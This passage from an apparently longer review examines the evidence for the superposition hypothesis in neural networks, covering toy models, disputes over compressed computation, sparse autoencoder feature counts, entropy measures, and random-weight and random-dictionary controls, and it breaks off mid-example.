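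Sparseness therefore enters the two methods at different points. Olshausen and Field penalize activity, so their method would push towards a sparse code for any data. In the toy model, the sparse list f is an input to the experiment, and the loss contains only reconstruction error. The activation h is usually not sparse, since one active feature can change every coordinate of h.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The units of that larger network are hypothetical, unlike the neurons of the cortical model. Finding sparsely active cells in the cortex would support the image model, but it would not be evidence that a language model compresses its features.

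### Computing with shared neurons

The results on packing concern storing features, but a network also has to compute new ones, which takes more neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, considers networks that must be able to rearrange n on-or-off features in any chosen order while keeping them compressed. A width of order √n log n is enough, and a width that grows more slowly than √(n log n) is not. Storing the features takes a width of only about log n when few are active. In their construction, each feature switches on a random set of neurons, and averaging over that set gives an estimate of the feature's value. The errors stay small enough for a few ReLU steps to round every value to 0 or 1.

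Whether training finds solutions like this is disputed. In 2025 Dan Braun and co-workers trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An obvious strategy is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

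Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The original network first placed the 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. It also had a residual connection, which adds the input directly to the output. Because the random directions were not quite perpendicular, a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. This is equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

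y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M contains the leakage. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. Larger random values in M gave a lower loss, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. A network trained with M lost its advantage immediately when they continued its training without it.

The neurons also aligned with the 50 strongest directions of M, as one would expect if they were fitting the leakage. The full mechanism is still unexplained, since a solution built by hand from M performed better than the obvious strategy but not as well as the trained network. But the experiments with M removed show that the original result was not evidence of computation in superposition.

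In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers, so the dispute is partly a group correcting its own result. With squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and the obvious strategy had 28 times its loss. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

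The exponent determines how much a large error counts relative to small ones. With squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. With the fourth power, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so ignoring an input adds far more to the loss than handling every input slightly badly.

The solution resembles Adler and Shavit's construction. Each input switches on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the set of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity produced by one input and moved it onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the second input's output became the largest. They also replaced the learned sets with ones designed to overlap as little as possible, which left three numbers to fit, and the loss rose by only 12%. This is much better evidence than the original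 loss comparison, because it shows how the network does the computation.

Some networks share dimensions even under squared error, including those of Scherlis and colleagues and one that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. Whether a network shares dimensions depends on both the task and the loss. Language models learn to predict the next token, with a loss that is neither squared error nor its fourth power, so these experiments can't show whether training them this way favors computation in superposition.

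## Evidence that trained networks hold more features than dimensions

In a toy model, the experimenter lists the features before training and can compare their number with the width of the layer, but nobody has such a list for a language model. To show directly that a language model's layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers would have to name more features than the layer has dimensions and read all of them from the activations with a single decoder. They instead have observations that superposition would explain, and each is strong evidence only to the extent that rival explanations are weak.

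### Neurons that respond to several things

The oldest of these observations is that trained networks have many polysemantic neurons. Superposition predicts them, because when there are more feature directions than neurons, the directions can't all line up with neurons.

Some of the mixing may come from how people interpret neurons, which is often by collecting the inputs that excite a neuron most and looking for themes. Bolukbasi and co-workers (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent themes for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a stricter standard, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activity also changes the model's behavior on both concepts it responds to.

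A neuron can meet this standard even if the network does not pack in more features than it has dimensions. The features may be perpendicular to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Features may also share a neuron by accident, which Lecomte and co-workers studied in networks with more neurons than they needed. If features happen to share a neuron at the start, a training penalty that favors sparseness, or noise during training, can keep them there.

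Features can easily start out on the same neuron by chance. Suppose 100 features each start out strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so on average about five pairs will. The chance that no pair shares a neuron is under 1%, even though at least nine tenths of the neurons are spare. Lecomte and co-workers established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

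Noise can also make neurons respond to several features, by making a network spread each feature over several neurons for redundancy. A 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves treats rotation, noise and a shortage of dimensions as competing explanations, and adopts the last as a working hypothesis. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

### Words with several senses

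The closest counterpart to the image case is the 2018 work on word embeddings by Arora and co-workers, the source of the earlier "tie" example. They proved that if text follows a particular generative model, which specifies how words are produced, the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "tie" meant a garment in three quarters of its uses and a drawn match in the rest, its vector would be close to 0.75 times the garment vector plus 0.25 times the match vector. They then used sparse coding to recover the sense vectors.

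Unlike the rest of the evidence, the word-sense result comes with a derivation of why the vectors for a word's senses should add up to the word's vector. There is also a reason to expect sparseness apart from the fit, because a word has only a few senses, much as a small image patch contains only a few objects. Addition is better justified for word vectors than for photographs, where surfaces hide one another.

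The proof depends on a model of text, though, and the simplest version of that model doesn't match what is found in practice. Estimating a sense's vector from the contexts where it occurs requires a further linear map, calculated from covariances. Shi and colleagues report that Arora and co-workers found this map differs from the identity, so it can't be left out.

A bigger limitation is that a word has the same embedding in every sentence. The vector for "tie" always contains both senses in the same proportions, whereas the superposition hypothesis is about activations whose coefficients change with the input. A transformer that reads "he loosened his tie" should represent the clothing feature strongly and the sporting one weakly. The theorem also concerns one word at a time, so it doesn't compare the number of senses in the language with the number of dimensions.

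### Compound words

In 2023 Gurnee and co-workers looked for features in the neurons of Pythia, a public family of language models. They tested more than a hundred yes-or-no properties of text with sparse probes, which are linear decoders limited to a few neurons, and gradually lowered that limit. A property is local if one neuron is enough to decode it, but the network may be spreading it across several neurons if the probe needs them.

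In the middle layers, single neurons detected contexts such as French text or program code. Removing one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron may therefore detect a context well but have little effect on the model's loss.

The evidence for superposition came from the early layers, where single neurons distinguished a compound word from other pairs that share one of its tokens. For example, such a neuron might fire for "hot dog" but not for "hot water" or "guard dog". These neurons also responded to unrelated phrases, so one neuron's activation could not identify the compound. For one compound, the summed activation of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

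A code like this could represent many features, since 100 neurons contain 161,700 different sets of three. But each of the three neurons might instead represent its own feature. Their joint activity rules out one possibility, that each neuron covers a different part of the compound's occurrences and the compound is the union of three narrower features. Shi and colleagues point out that the test doesn't rule out another possibility, that each neuron detects a finer property and the compound occurs where all three properties are present.

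Gurnee and co-workers interpret the pattern as superposition but say they did not try to show that there are more features than neurons. Showing this in a layer of 2,048 neurons would require more than 2,048 such compounds, all readable by the same decoder. The study is good evidence that early layers use combinations of neurons, but it does not establish how many features those layers hold.

### Millions of latents

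The largest feature counts come from sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that the method recovered interpretable latents from a small one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries and called a latent dead if it never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

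| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Latents that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic has not published the model's width, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of latents per dimension. That number must be large, because a layer would need a million dimensions to have as many as even the smallest dictionary has latents.

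Whether the number of latents in a dictionary is also a count of features depends on what qualifies a latent as a feature. Templeton and colleagues start from the linear representation and superposition hypotheses and don't offer their dictionaries as a test of superposition. They write that dictionary learning is the natural method for anyone who believes these hypotheses. Its success is evidence for them only if it would be surprising in a network where they were false.

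One latent in the sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to transport infrastructure. To check such descriptions, they had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated a latent matched its description. They also changed the values of latents and saw the expected changes in what Sonnet wrote. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Nothing in that training connected words with images, so the connection must come from Sonnet. However, the four latents in the rating test were chosen because they were easy to interpret, and Shi and colleagues note that the examples of changed outputs were selected successes, with the size of each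 change tuned by hand.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many latents are much easier to interpret than single neurons. Superposition would explain this, but so would a layer with only as many features as neurons, if those features were perpendicular to each other and not aligned with the neuron axes. In that layer, a method that searches for directions would find more interpretable units than one that inspects neurons. Only the number of latents can distinguish the two explanations.

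The feature count is the weakest part of the evidence, because the researcher sets the dictionary's width and the number of active latents in the table keeps growing with it. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically need larger dictionaries before they get their own latents. The growth may therefore reflect a long tail of rare features that smaller dictionaries miss. Templeton and colleagues expect the total number of features to be orders of magnitude larger than the number they recovered.

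A dictionary can also grow by dividing the same few features more finely. Suppose part of a layer represents the time of year as an angle on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart, with one active at a time, reconstruct the points with an average squared error of about 2.3% of their squared length. Each of the twelve latents has an accurate description, such as "early March". Doubling the atoms to 24 reduces the error to 0.6% and makes the descriptions more precise, although the layer hasn't changed. Engels and co-workers found circular representations of days, months and years in language models, each in two dimensions, and changing them altered the models' answers on two tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether those circles are single quantities or many correlated features.

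One might reply that the Golden Gate Bridge latent does not represent part of a circular feature. And even if only one in a hundred of the 11.7 million active latents were a separate feature, there would be about 117,000 features, well above the number of dimensions.

That discount may be too small, because the sparsity penalty can favor combining features that often occur together. In the earlier example with the vector (1, 1), it favored one diagonal atom over two separate ones. Shi and colleagues describe the same incentive in sparse autoencoders, where one latent for a combination of properties requires less total activity than a separate latent for each property. A layer with 1,000 perpendicular features has no superposition, but it has 499,500 pairs of features and far more triples. A wide enough dictionary could fill up with interpretable combinations, such as "bridge" with "San Francisco",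 and we could not infer the number of underlying features from its size.

To count latents as features, a researcher would have to show that they aren't parts or combinations of a smaller set of features. This requires checking that each latent's strength can vary separately from the others and that the network processes each one separately. High interpretability scores aren't enough, since autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The dictionaries are good evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represents many specific concepts along directions in its activations, but much weaker evidence of how many features it has.

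### A predicted exponent

In 2025 Liu and co-workers derived a numerical prediction from superposition and tested it in real models. When feature directions are spread out evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, because the squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1 and so average 1/m each. Doubling the width m therefore halves the average squared overlap. In their toy model the loss falls in the same proportion, so they predict that loss is proportional to 1/m, an exponent of 1.

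They fitted this relation to open-weight language models and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to 1, though the gap is a little over twice the stated uncertainty. Unlike the observation of polysemantic neurons, this fit tests a quantitative prediction that could have failed.

However, other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Wider models usually have more layers and parameters too, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. The toy model also doesn't always predict an exponent of 1. If feature frequencies fall off steeply, as a power law with exponent α, the loss exponent approaches 2(α − 1), which varies with α. Liu and co-workers measured a frequency exponent near 1 for tokens and place it within the regime they compare with the toy model.

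Their measurements use tokens as the features and cover only the output head, the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, there are about 65 tokens per dimension, so the rows of the matrix must overlap. Counting tokens as features therefore guarantees more features than dimensions, whatever the measurements show.

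A language model's input tokens are in superposition by the two-part definition given earlier. The model starts by replacing each token with a vector from a table. These vectors overlap, but a decoder can identify the token exactly by looking up the matching vector. This is the easiest possible case, because only one token is present at each position. By the same standard, a single number that gives the hour of the day from 1 to 24 holds 24 features in one dimension. The disputed part of the hypothesis concerns features that occur together, such as the topic, language and tone of a sentence. It can't be tested with tokens at a single position.

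Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports an interpretation of the output head but leaves open the mechanism elsewhere in the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with the width or the feature statistics. Such a test would give stronger evidence than another match between exponents because it would connect the loss directly to the overlaps.

### Counting with entropy

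Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to turn the number of latents into a proper measurement. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer of N neurons, add up how strongly each latent fires over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of "effective features" is then

F = e^H, with H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

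where H is the entropy of the shares. They say that a layer is in superposition if F/N is greater than 1. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, but if one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Latents that rarely fire add little, so a dictionary full of near-dead latents doesn't inflate the result much.

In 100 toy networks that represent 20 features with 5 neurons, the measure's values from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. But correlation ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every estimate were double the true value.

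The measure is useful partly because it can give evidence against superposition. Bereska and colleagues applied it to small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. The reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model had about 10. As they reduced the number of dimensions, F/N rose toward 1 and stopped there, and the models failed when compressed further. They suggest that these tasks keep most features active on most inputs, so the features lack the sparsity that superposition needs. If they are right, whether a trained network uses superposition depends on its task.

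In an early layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired at least once. The paper gives two values for the number of effective features in that layer, 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a caption. The value in the caption is given as 20 times the number of neurons, which would make 5,600 about 11 times. The estimate settled after about 20,000 samples, which suggests that the sample was large enough but doesn't show that the dictionary was the right size.

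Flaws in the dictionary distort the measure computed from it. When Bereska and colleagues tested a small network trained on parity problems, F leveled off as the dictionary grew, as long as the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing across all the dictionary sizes they tried, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into pieces. F can also be too high when activations take both signs. Suppose each of N neurons carries one independent quantity that can be positive or negative. Latents can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two for each quantity, and if all the latents have equal shares, F/N is 2 even though no two quantities share a neuron. F doesn't measure whether directions overlap or whether a decoder can recover the features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal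 count.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, surprisingly reduced F by up to 50%. Earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network must store features redundantly to retain them when neurons are switched off. Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant storage leaves room for fewer features. If so, a network can become more polysemantic while superposition decreases, which is another reason not to treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition.

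They also tested whether superposition decreases when a network is trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to mislead it. A decrease would be expected because overlapping features give an attacker many small interferences to add together, and Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy model. In image classifiers with ten classes, this training reduced F by as much as 60%. With only two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value, and wider networks also tended to gain effective features. Either superposition isn't the main cause of vulnerability in these networks or F doesn't track superposition well enough to show it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

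### More concepts than dimensions

The most intuitive argument for the superposition hypothesis makes it plausible without any measurements, but skips several steps. A good language model can discuss far more people, places, idioms and kinds of programming error than a layer has dimensions, which is usually a few hundred or a few thousand. The layer therefore seems to represent more features than it has dimensions.

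A small network probably does not represent most of what is in the world, because it has to use its capacity for common words and grammar. That claim is less convincing for a large network that answers questions about obscure towns, since it clearly has the information somewhere.

But a network can store a fact without having a feature for it in a given layer. For example, the weights might store the fact that a town is in Norway, while a middle layer represents only the identity of the town and a later layer looks up the country if it is needed. Conversely, a decoder may find a property in a layer even if the network doesn't use that property. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and co-workers that suitable random, untrained networks with one layer allow a linear readout of whether any given pair of input features is active together. The error shrinks as the layer gets wider.

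The argument also assumes that each concept has its own direction, but a concept might instead be a combination of features. A network that represents the Golden Gate Bridge as a bridge, a landmark and something in San Francisco doesn't need a fourth direction for it. Twenty features that are each on or off can distinguish 1,048,576 concepts, and they fit on perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Hinton and other researchers discussed in the 1980s how a network might represent a concept through a pattern over many units.

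So the argument must also assume that the network keeps separate directions for a large share of these concepts in the same layer. Steering with a single latent gives some support for this for individual concepts, but it leaves open the original question of whether the layer has separate directions for more concepts than it has dimensions.

### How two reviews grade the hypothesis

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the hypothesis in a strong form, in which activations represent far more features than they have dimensions. It calls this "a hypothesis, not an established fact" for large language models, mainly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes and dictionary methods can find interpretable latents even without superposition. It still considers the dictionaries suggestive, because they indicate that directions carry more meaning than neurons do.

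Shi and colleagues don't give a single verdict. They grade claims about features on six levels:

1. Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than chance.
2. A decoder of a stated kind recovers it to a stated accuracy.
3. The method identifies the feature's actual direction.
4. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the model's behavior.
5. Changing the feature changes behavior in the way the claim predicts.
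6. The account predicts the results of new interventions that it was not fitted to.

A linear probe usually supports a claim at the first or second level, and Templeton and colleagues' steering experiments support one at the fifth for the latents they tested. None of the six levels concerns the number of features, so a researcher could reach the top level for many latents without showing that they outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues say that a successful intervention doesn't establish this. They use the packing degree for the number of features, and calculating it requires a set of features to test.

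Neither review treats the hypothesis as refuted. Language models have some latents that are active on a large share of inputs and some representations that lie along curves. Shi and colleagues think these cases fall outside the theory's assumptions and so don't contradict what it proves.

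## Whether the sparsity belongs to the network or to its data

A dictionary fitted to activations can be full of latents that people find easy to describe, even if the network never works with the things they describe. Text is itself sparse. A sentence uses a handful of words out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands and touches on very few of the people, places and topics that language covers. Activations depend on the text, so some of this sparseness may reach them without the network having learned anything. The objection has three premises:

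1. The data have sparse generators, such as words and topics, and few of them are present at a time.
2. A network's activations carry traces of these generators, whatever the network does with them.
3. A sparse dictionary finds sparse structure in activations, wherever the structure came from.

If all three are true, researchers should expect to find interpretable latents whether or not the network computes with them, so finding them is weak evidence about how the network works. Random filters also gave heavy-tailed outputs on photographs, but that problem was milder because the claim there was about the data.

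### A network that draws animals

A participant in an online discussion among interpretability researchers put the objection as a thought experiment in which a transformer draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers summarize the request as fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to draw, with geometric procedures that don't involve the concept of a giraffe.

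A researcher then fits a sparse autoencoder to the later layers, using requests for far more kinds of animal than each layer has dimensions. Each layer holds fifty variables, which could all be perpendicular, so there need be no superposition. But the latents would probably be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and a larger dictionary would add "fat giraffe". From these, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer packs thousands of animals into a small space.

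An example with two variables shows why the autoencoder learns atoms for animals. Suppose the layer stores height and furriness on two perpendicular axes, with giraffes at (5, 1) and bears at (2, 4). With atoms of length 1 along the axes, the giraffe has coefficients of 5 and 1, which total 6. With an atom of length 1 pointing straight at the giraffe, it has a single coefficient of about 5.1. An atom pointing at the bear likewise reduces the bear's total from 6 to about 4.5. A penalty on total activity therefore favors one atom per animal, even though the drawing layers take height and furriness as separate inputs.

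The difference matters for animals outside the data. The two animal atoms can still reconstruct the activation for a tall, furry creature at (5, 5), as 0.56 of a giraffe plus 1.11 of a bear, but nothing in the drawing layers corresponds to that mixture. In the original example, someone who sets the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn gets a drawing of a unicorn, even if the training data had no unicorns and the first thirty layers could never have produced those settings.

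The argument also gives a reason to expect dense variables in networks that generalize well. Good summary variables can take their values in any combination, as temperature and volume can for a gas, so a few of them cover a huge number of cases. Sparse variables are partly redundant, because if "giraffe" is active, "elephant" almost certainly isn't. A network with limited space could compress out that redundancy.

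### One task at a time

A reply in the same discussion accepts the animal case but denies that a language model is similar. The animal network performs its one task on every input, whereas a language model has a huge number of tasks and performs roughly one at a time. The variables for any one task are therefore idle most of the time, even if they are all active during that task.

Suppose there are 10,000 tasks with 50 variables each. A layer that gave every variable its own dimension would need 500,000 dimensions, and a typical input would use only 50 of them, or 0.01%. Most of that space would represent combinations that make no sense, such as the height of an animal together with the mood of a Latin verb. A network with a few thousand dimensions can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. The tasks are then in superposition, but the variables within each task are dense.

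The reply also argues that a sparse autoencoder might find the right variables because all the tasks must share a limited number of latents. A dictionary of a million latents has room for 50 per task across 10,000 tasks, but not for 1,000 per task, one for each animal or its equivalent. The limit on latents therefore works against the sparsity penalty.

This defense weakens as dictionaries grow. In the example, ten million latents would be enough to give every task a thousand of its own, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had more than thirty million. The largest dictionaries, which give the most impressive feature counts, have the least pressure to avoid splitting the network's own variables. The defense also rests on a plausible guess about how many tasks there are and how much they overlap, which its author supported with intuitions but no measurements.

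Even according to the reply, the sparsity comes from the data, because users and texts call for one task at a time. This is consistent with the superposition hypothesis, which requires sparse features in the data for overlap to be useful. Under the hypothesis, training has also adapted the network to those features, and researchers can test this by comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

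### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model whose weights, including the table of token embeddings, they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as each original matrix;
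- a model with the same noise but with the trained embedding and output tables left in place;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

Each autoencoder had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at a time. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description from the passages that activated the latent most. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a set of passages activate the latent.

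In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version fed random vectors scored near chance. On standard measures of reconstruction, the trained and randomized versions were also much closer to each other than either was to the random-vector version. Repeating some of the experiments with autoencoders trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

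Scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Bricken and co-workers had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for randomized versions of their smallest model. An informal experiment on different layers of that model gave consistent results. With random weights, most latents fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, in no obvious pattern, and the best responded to single tokens. When the experimenters kept the trained embeddings, the best latents responded to small groups of related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

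The latents of large random networks are of the same simple kind. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires on one token has zero entropy, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomized models it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. One latent of an untrained network responded to "papers" and another to "trainers", whereas a latent in a middle layer of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

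The automated descriptions can hide this difference. A latent in one randomized model fired on "small" in all three of its strongest examples, but was described as responding to adjectives for size, or nouns described in terms of their size. Another fired on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but was described as responding to people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only the descriptions would think both latents were more abstract than they are.

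The random-vector version keeps all the trained weights and removes only the fixed link between a word and its vector. Its scores fall to chance, which is evidence about the first premise, that the sparseness starts in the data. The second premise is that a network passes on traces of it. The randomized versions test this by removing the learning while keeping the link, and many latents remain easy to describe.

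The algebra makes this unsurprising for a single linear layer. If the input is x = Ds + noise and the layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)s + W × noise

The coefficients s are unchanged, so the output is as sparse as the input, with WD as its dictionary. This is true of any W, including a random one. If W maps some directions to zero, a decoder may be unable to recover s, but the output is still a sparse combination of the columns of WD.

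Real layers also have non-linear steps, which may add sparseness of their own. Heap and colleagues passed two artificial datasets through a small random network with ReLU neurons. One was built from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with five active on average, and the other was Gaussian, with no sparse features. At the same accuracy, autoencoders could represent the sparse inputs with much less activity than the Gaussian ones, but the gap was small for the network's outputs. A random network can therefore make data without sparse features look almost as sparse as data with them. Heap and colleagues don't decide whether this effect or the inherited sparseness explains more of their results in transformers.

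### Chess positions

Random networks score far lower on a different kind of test. In 2024 Karvonen and co-workers fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers trained on records of board games, including chess. Many properties of a chess position are known exactly, such as whether there is a knight on f3, so the researchers could check latents against the board without using a language model to describe them.

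Their first measure, coverage, is the best score any latent achieves at detecting a property, averaged over all the properties, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for a model with random weights. Their second, board reconstruction, measures how much of the position one can rebuild from the latents that detect a property with few false alarms. It was 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for the random one.

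Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. They suggest that sparsity and meaning tend to coincide in language, where a word like "serendipitous" is rare and also names a concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Another, simpler explanation is that the record of a game lists moves, and no single token gives the position of every piece. To represent that the knight is still on f3, a network has to combine the moves so far. Random weights have not been trained to do this in a usable form, so a random network is unlikely to pass a test for such a property.

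So the second premise holds for properties that can be read directly from the input and largely fails for those that must be computed. The chess result suggests checking language model latents for properties that depend on several words at once, though researchers rarely have a complete set of correct labels for text as they do for a chess board.

Neither kind of random-weight control refutes the animal argument. The animal network is also trained, and its layers hold information that a random network would lack, yet "giraffe" is not one of the variables it uses to draw.

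### Dictionaries with random directions

The third premise concerns the dictionary, and testing it requires a random dictionary on a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fitted autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, to a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. Besides ordinary autoencoders, they trained three restricted kinds. The first kept every atom at its random starting direction. The second let each atom move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third kept the encoder's weights at their random starting values, so training could change only the atoms and the thresholds at which latents fire.

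They scored the dictionaries in several ways. Probing measures how well a single latent picks out a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between two inputs. For example, they move values from the token "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

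| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, a dictionary whose atoms stayed near their random starting values scored 0.87, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. This comparison has attracted attention, but it is easy to overstate, because a dictionary whose atoms were completely fixed explained a third less variance and scored a quarter lower on editing.

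The restriction in the near-random version is also weaker than it sounds. A unit-length atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 that training can point in any perpendicular direction. The atom then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an atom has a negligible chance of being able to reach a given feature's exact direction, but it can still turn a long way toward the feature.

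They also tried tighter limits, including a required similarity of 0.95, which lets an atom reach an overlap of only about 0.3 with a new direction. The editing score was still 0.68, but explained variance fell to 0.69. Editing thus seems to need some learning of directions, but not much. A good editing score doesn't show that the atoms point in the same directions as the network's features.

A simpler explanation for the high interpretability scores is that the encoder was free to learn in both dictionaries with restricted atoms. The encoder determines which passages activate a latent, and the score depends on those passages. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment shows that people can understand when a latent fires even if its atom points in a nearly arbitrary direction, but it does not show that random latents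 are as readable as trained ones.

At a later layer of the same model, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.51 on editing and every restricted one scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one. The difference in explained variance, by contrast, was statistically significant in all thirty comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made across layers and models.

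These results support a stronger version of the objection's third premise. A dictionary can score well without finding the structure in the activations, whether that structure comes from the network or from the data. The results don't show where the structure comes from, because every network in the experiment was trained. Korznikov and colleagues also found poor recovery of known features in artificial data, but that is a separate problem of whether the fit can identify its components.

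### A circuit with known variables

High scores are harder to achieve when the experimenters know what the network computes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task whose computation earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Some of the model's components detect which name occurs twice and where, and others use this information to copy the remaining name to the output.

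Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three properties: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They built a supervised dictionary from these labels, with atoms computed for each value of each property. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from this dictionary preserved its performance on the task, and changing the coefficients in the reconstructions changed its answers as predicted. They used the dictionary as a standard for evaluating dictionaries from sparse autoencoders.

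The editing test starts with two sentences that differ in one property. An algorithm may remove some of the latents active in the first and add some active in the second. Makelov and colleagues compare the result with the effect of replacing the whole activation. They also count the latents changed and measure the size of the edit, because almost any dictionary can produce the right answer if the edit replaces most of the activation.

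Autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences could edit a property with fewer changes than those trained on general text, but both did worse than the supervised dictionary. In the 2025 version of the study, random directions did markedly worse on the same circuit. The limit on the number of changes may explain the contrast with Korznikov and colleagues' near-matches, since a large enough set of random directions can add up to almost any edit.

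Makelov and colleagues also found a real example of what the animal argument predicts. The circuit uses the order of the names as a single yes-or-no variable, but the autoencoders tended to split such variables among far more than two latents, many of them without a clear interpretation.

### Why readable is not the same as used

Hänni and co-workers use random networks to show how easily a property can be read from a layer. Their example is the AND of two input features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer has 10,000 ReLU neurons and each input feature connects to a random tenth of them with a weight of 1. Each neuron adds up its active inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

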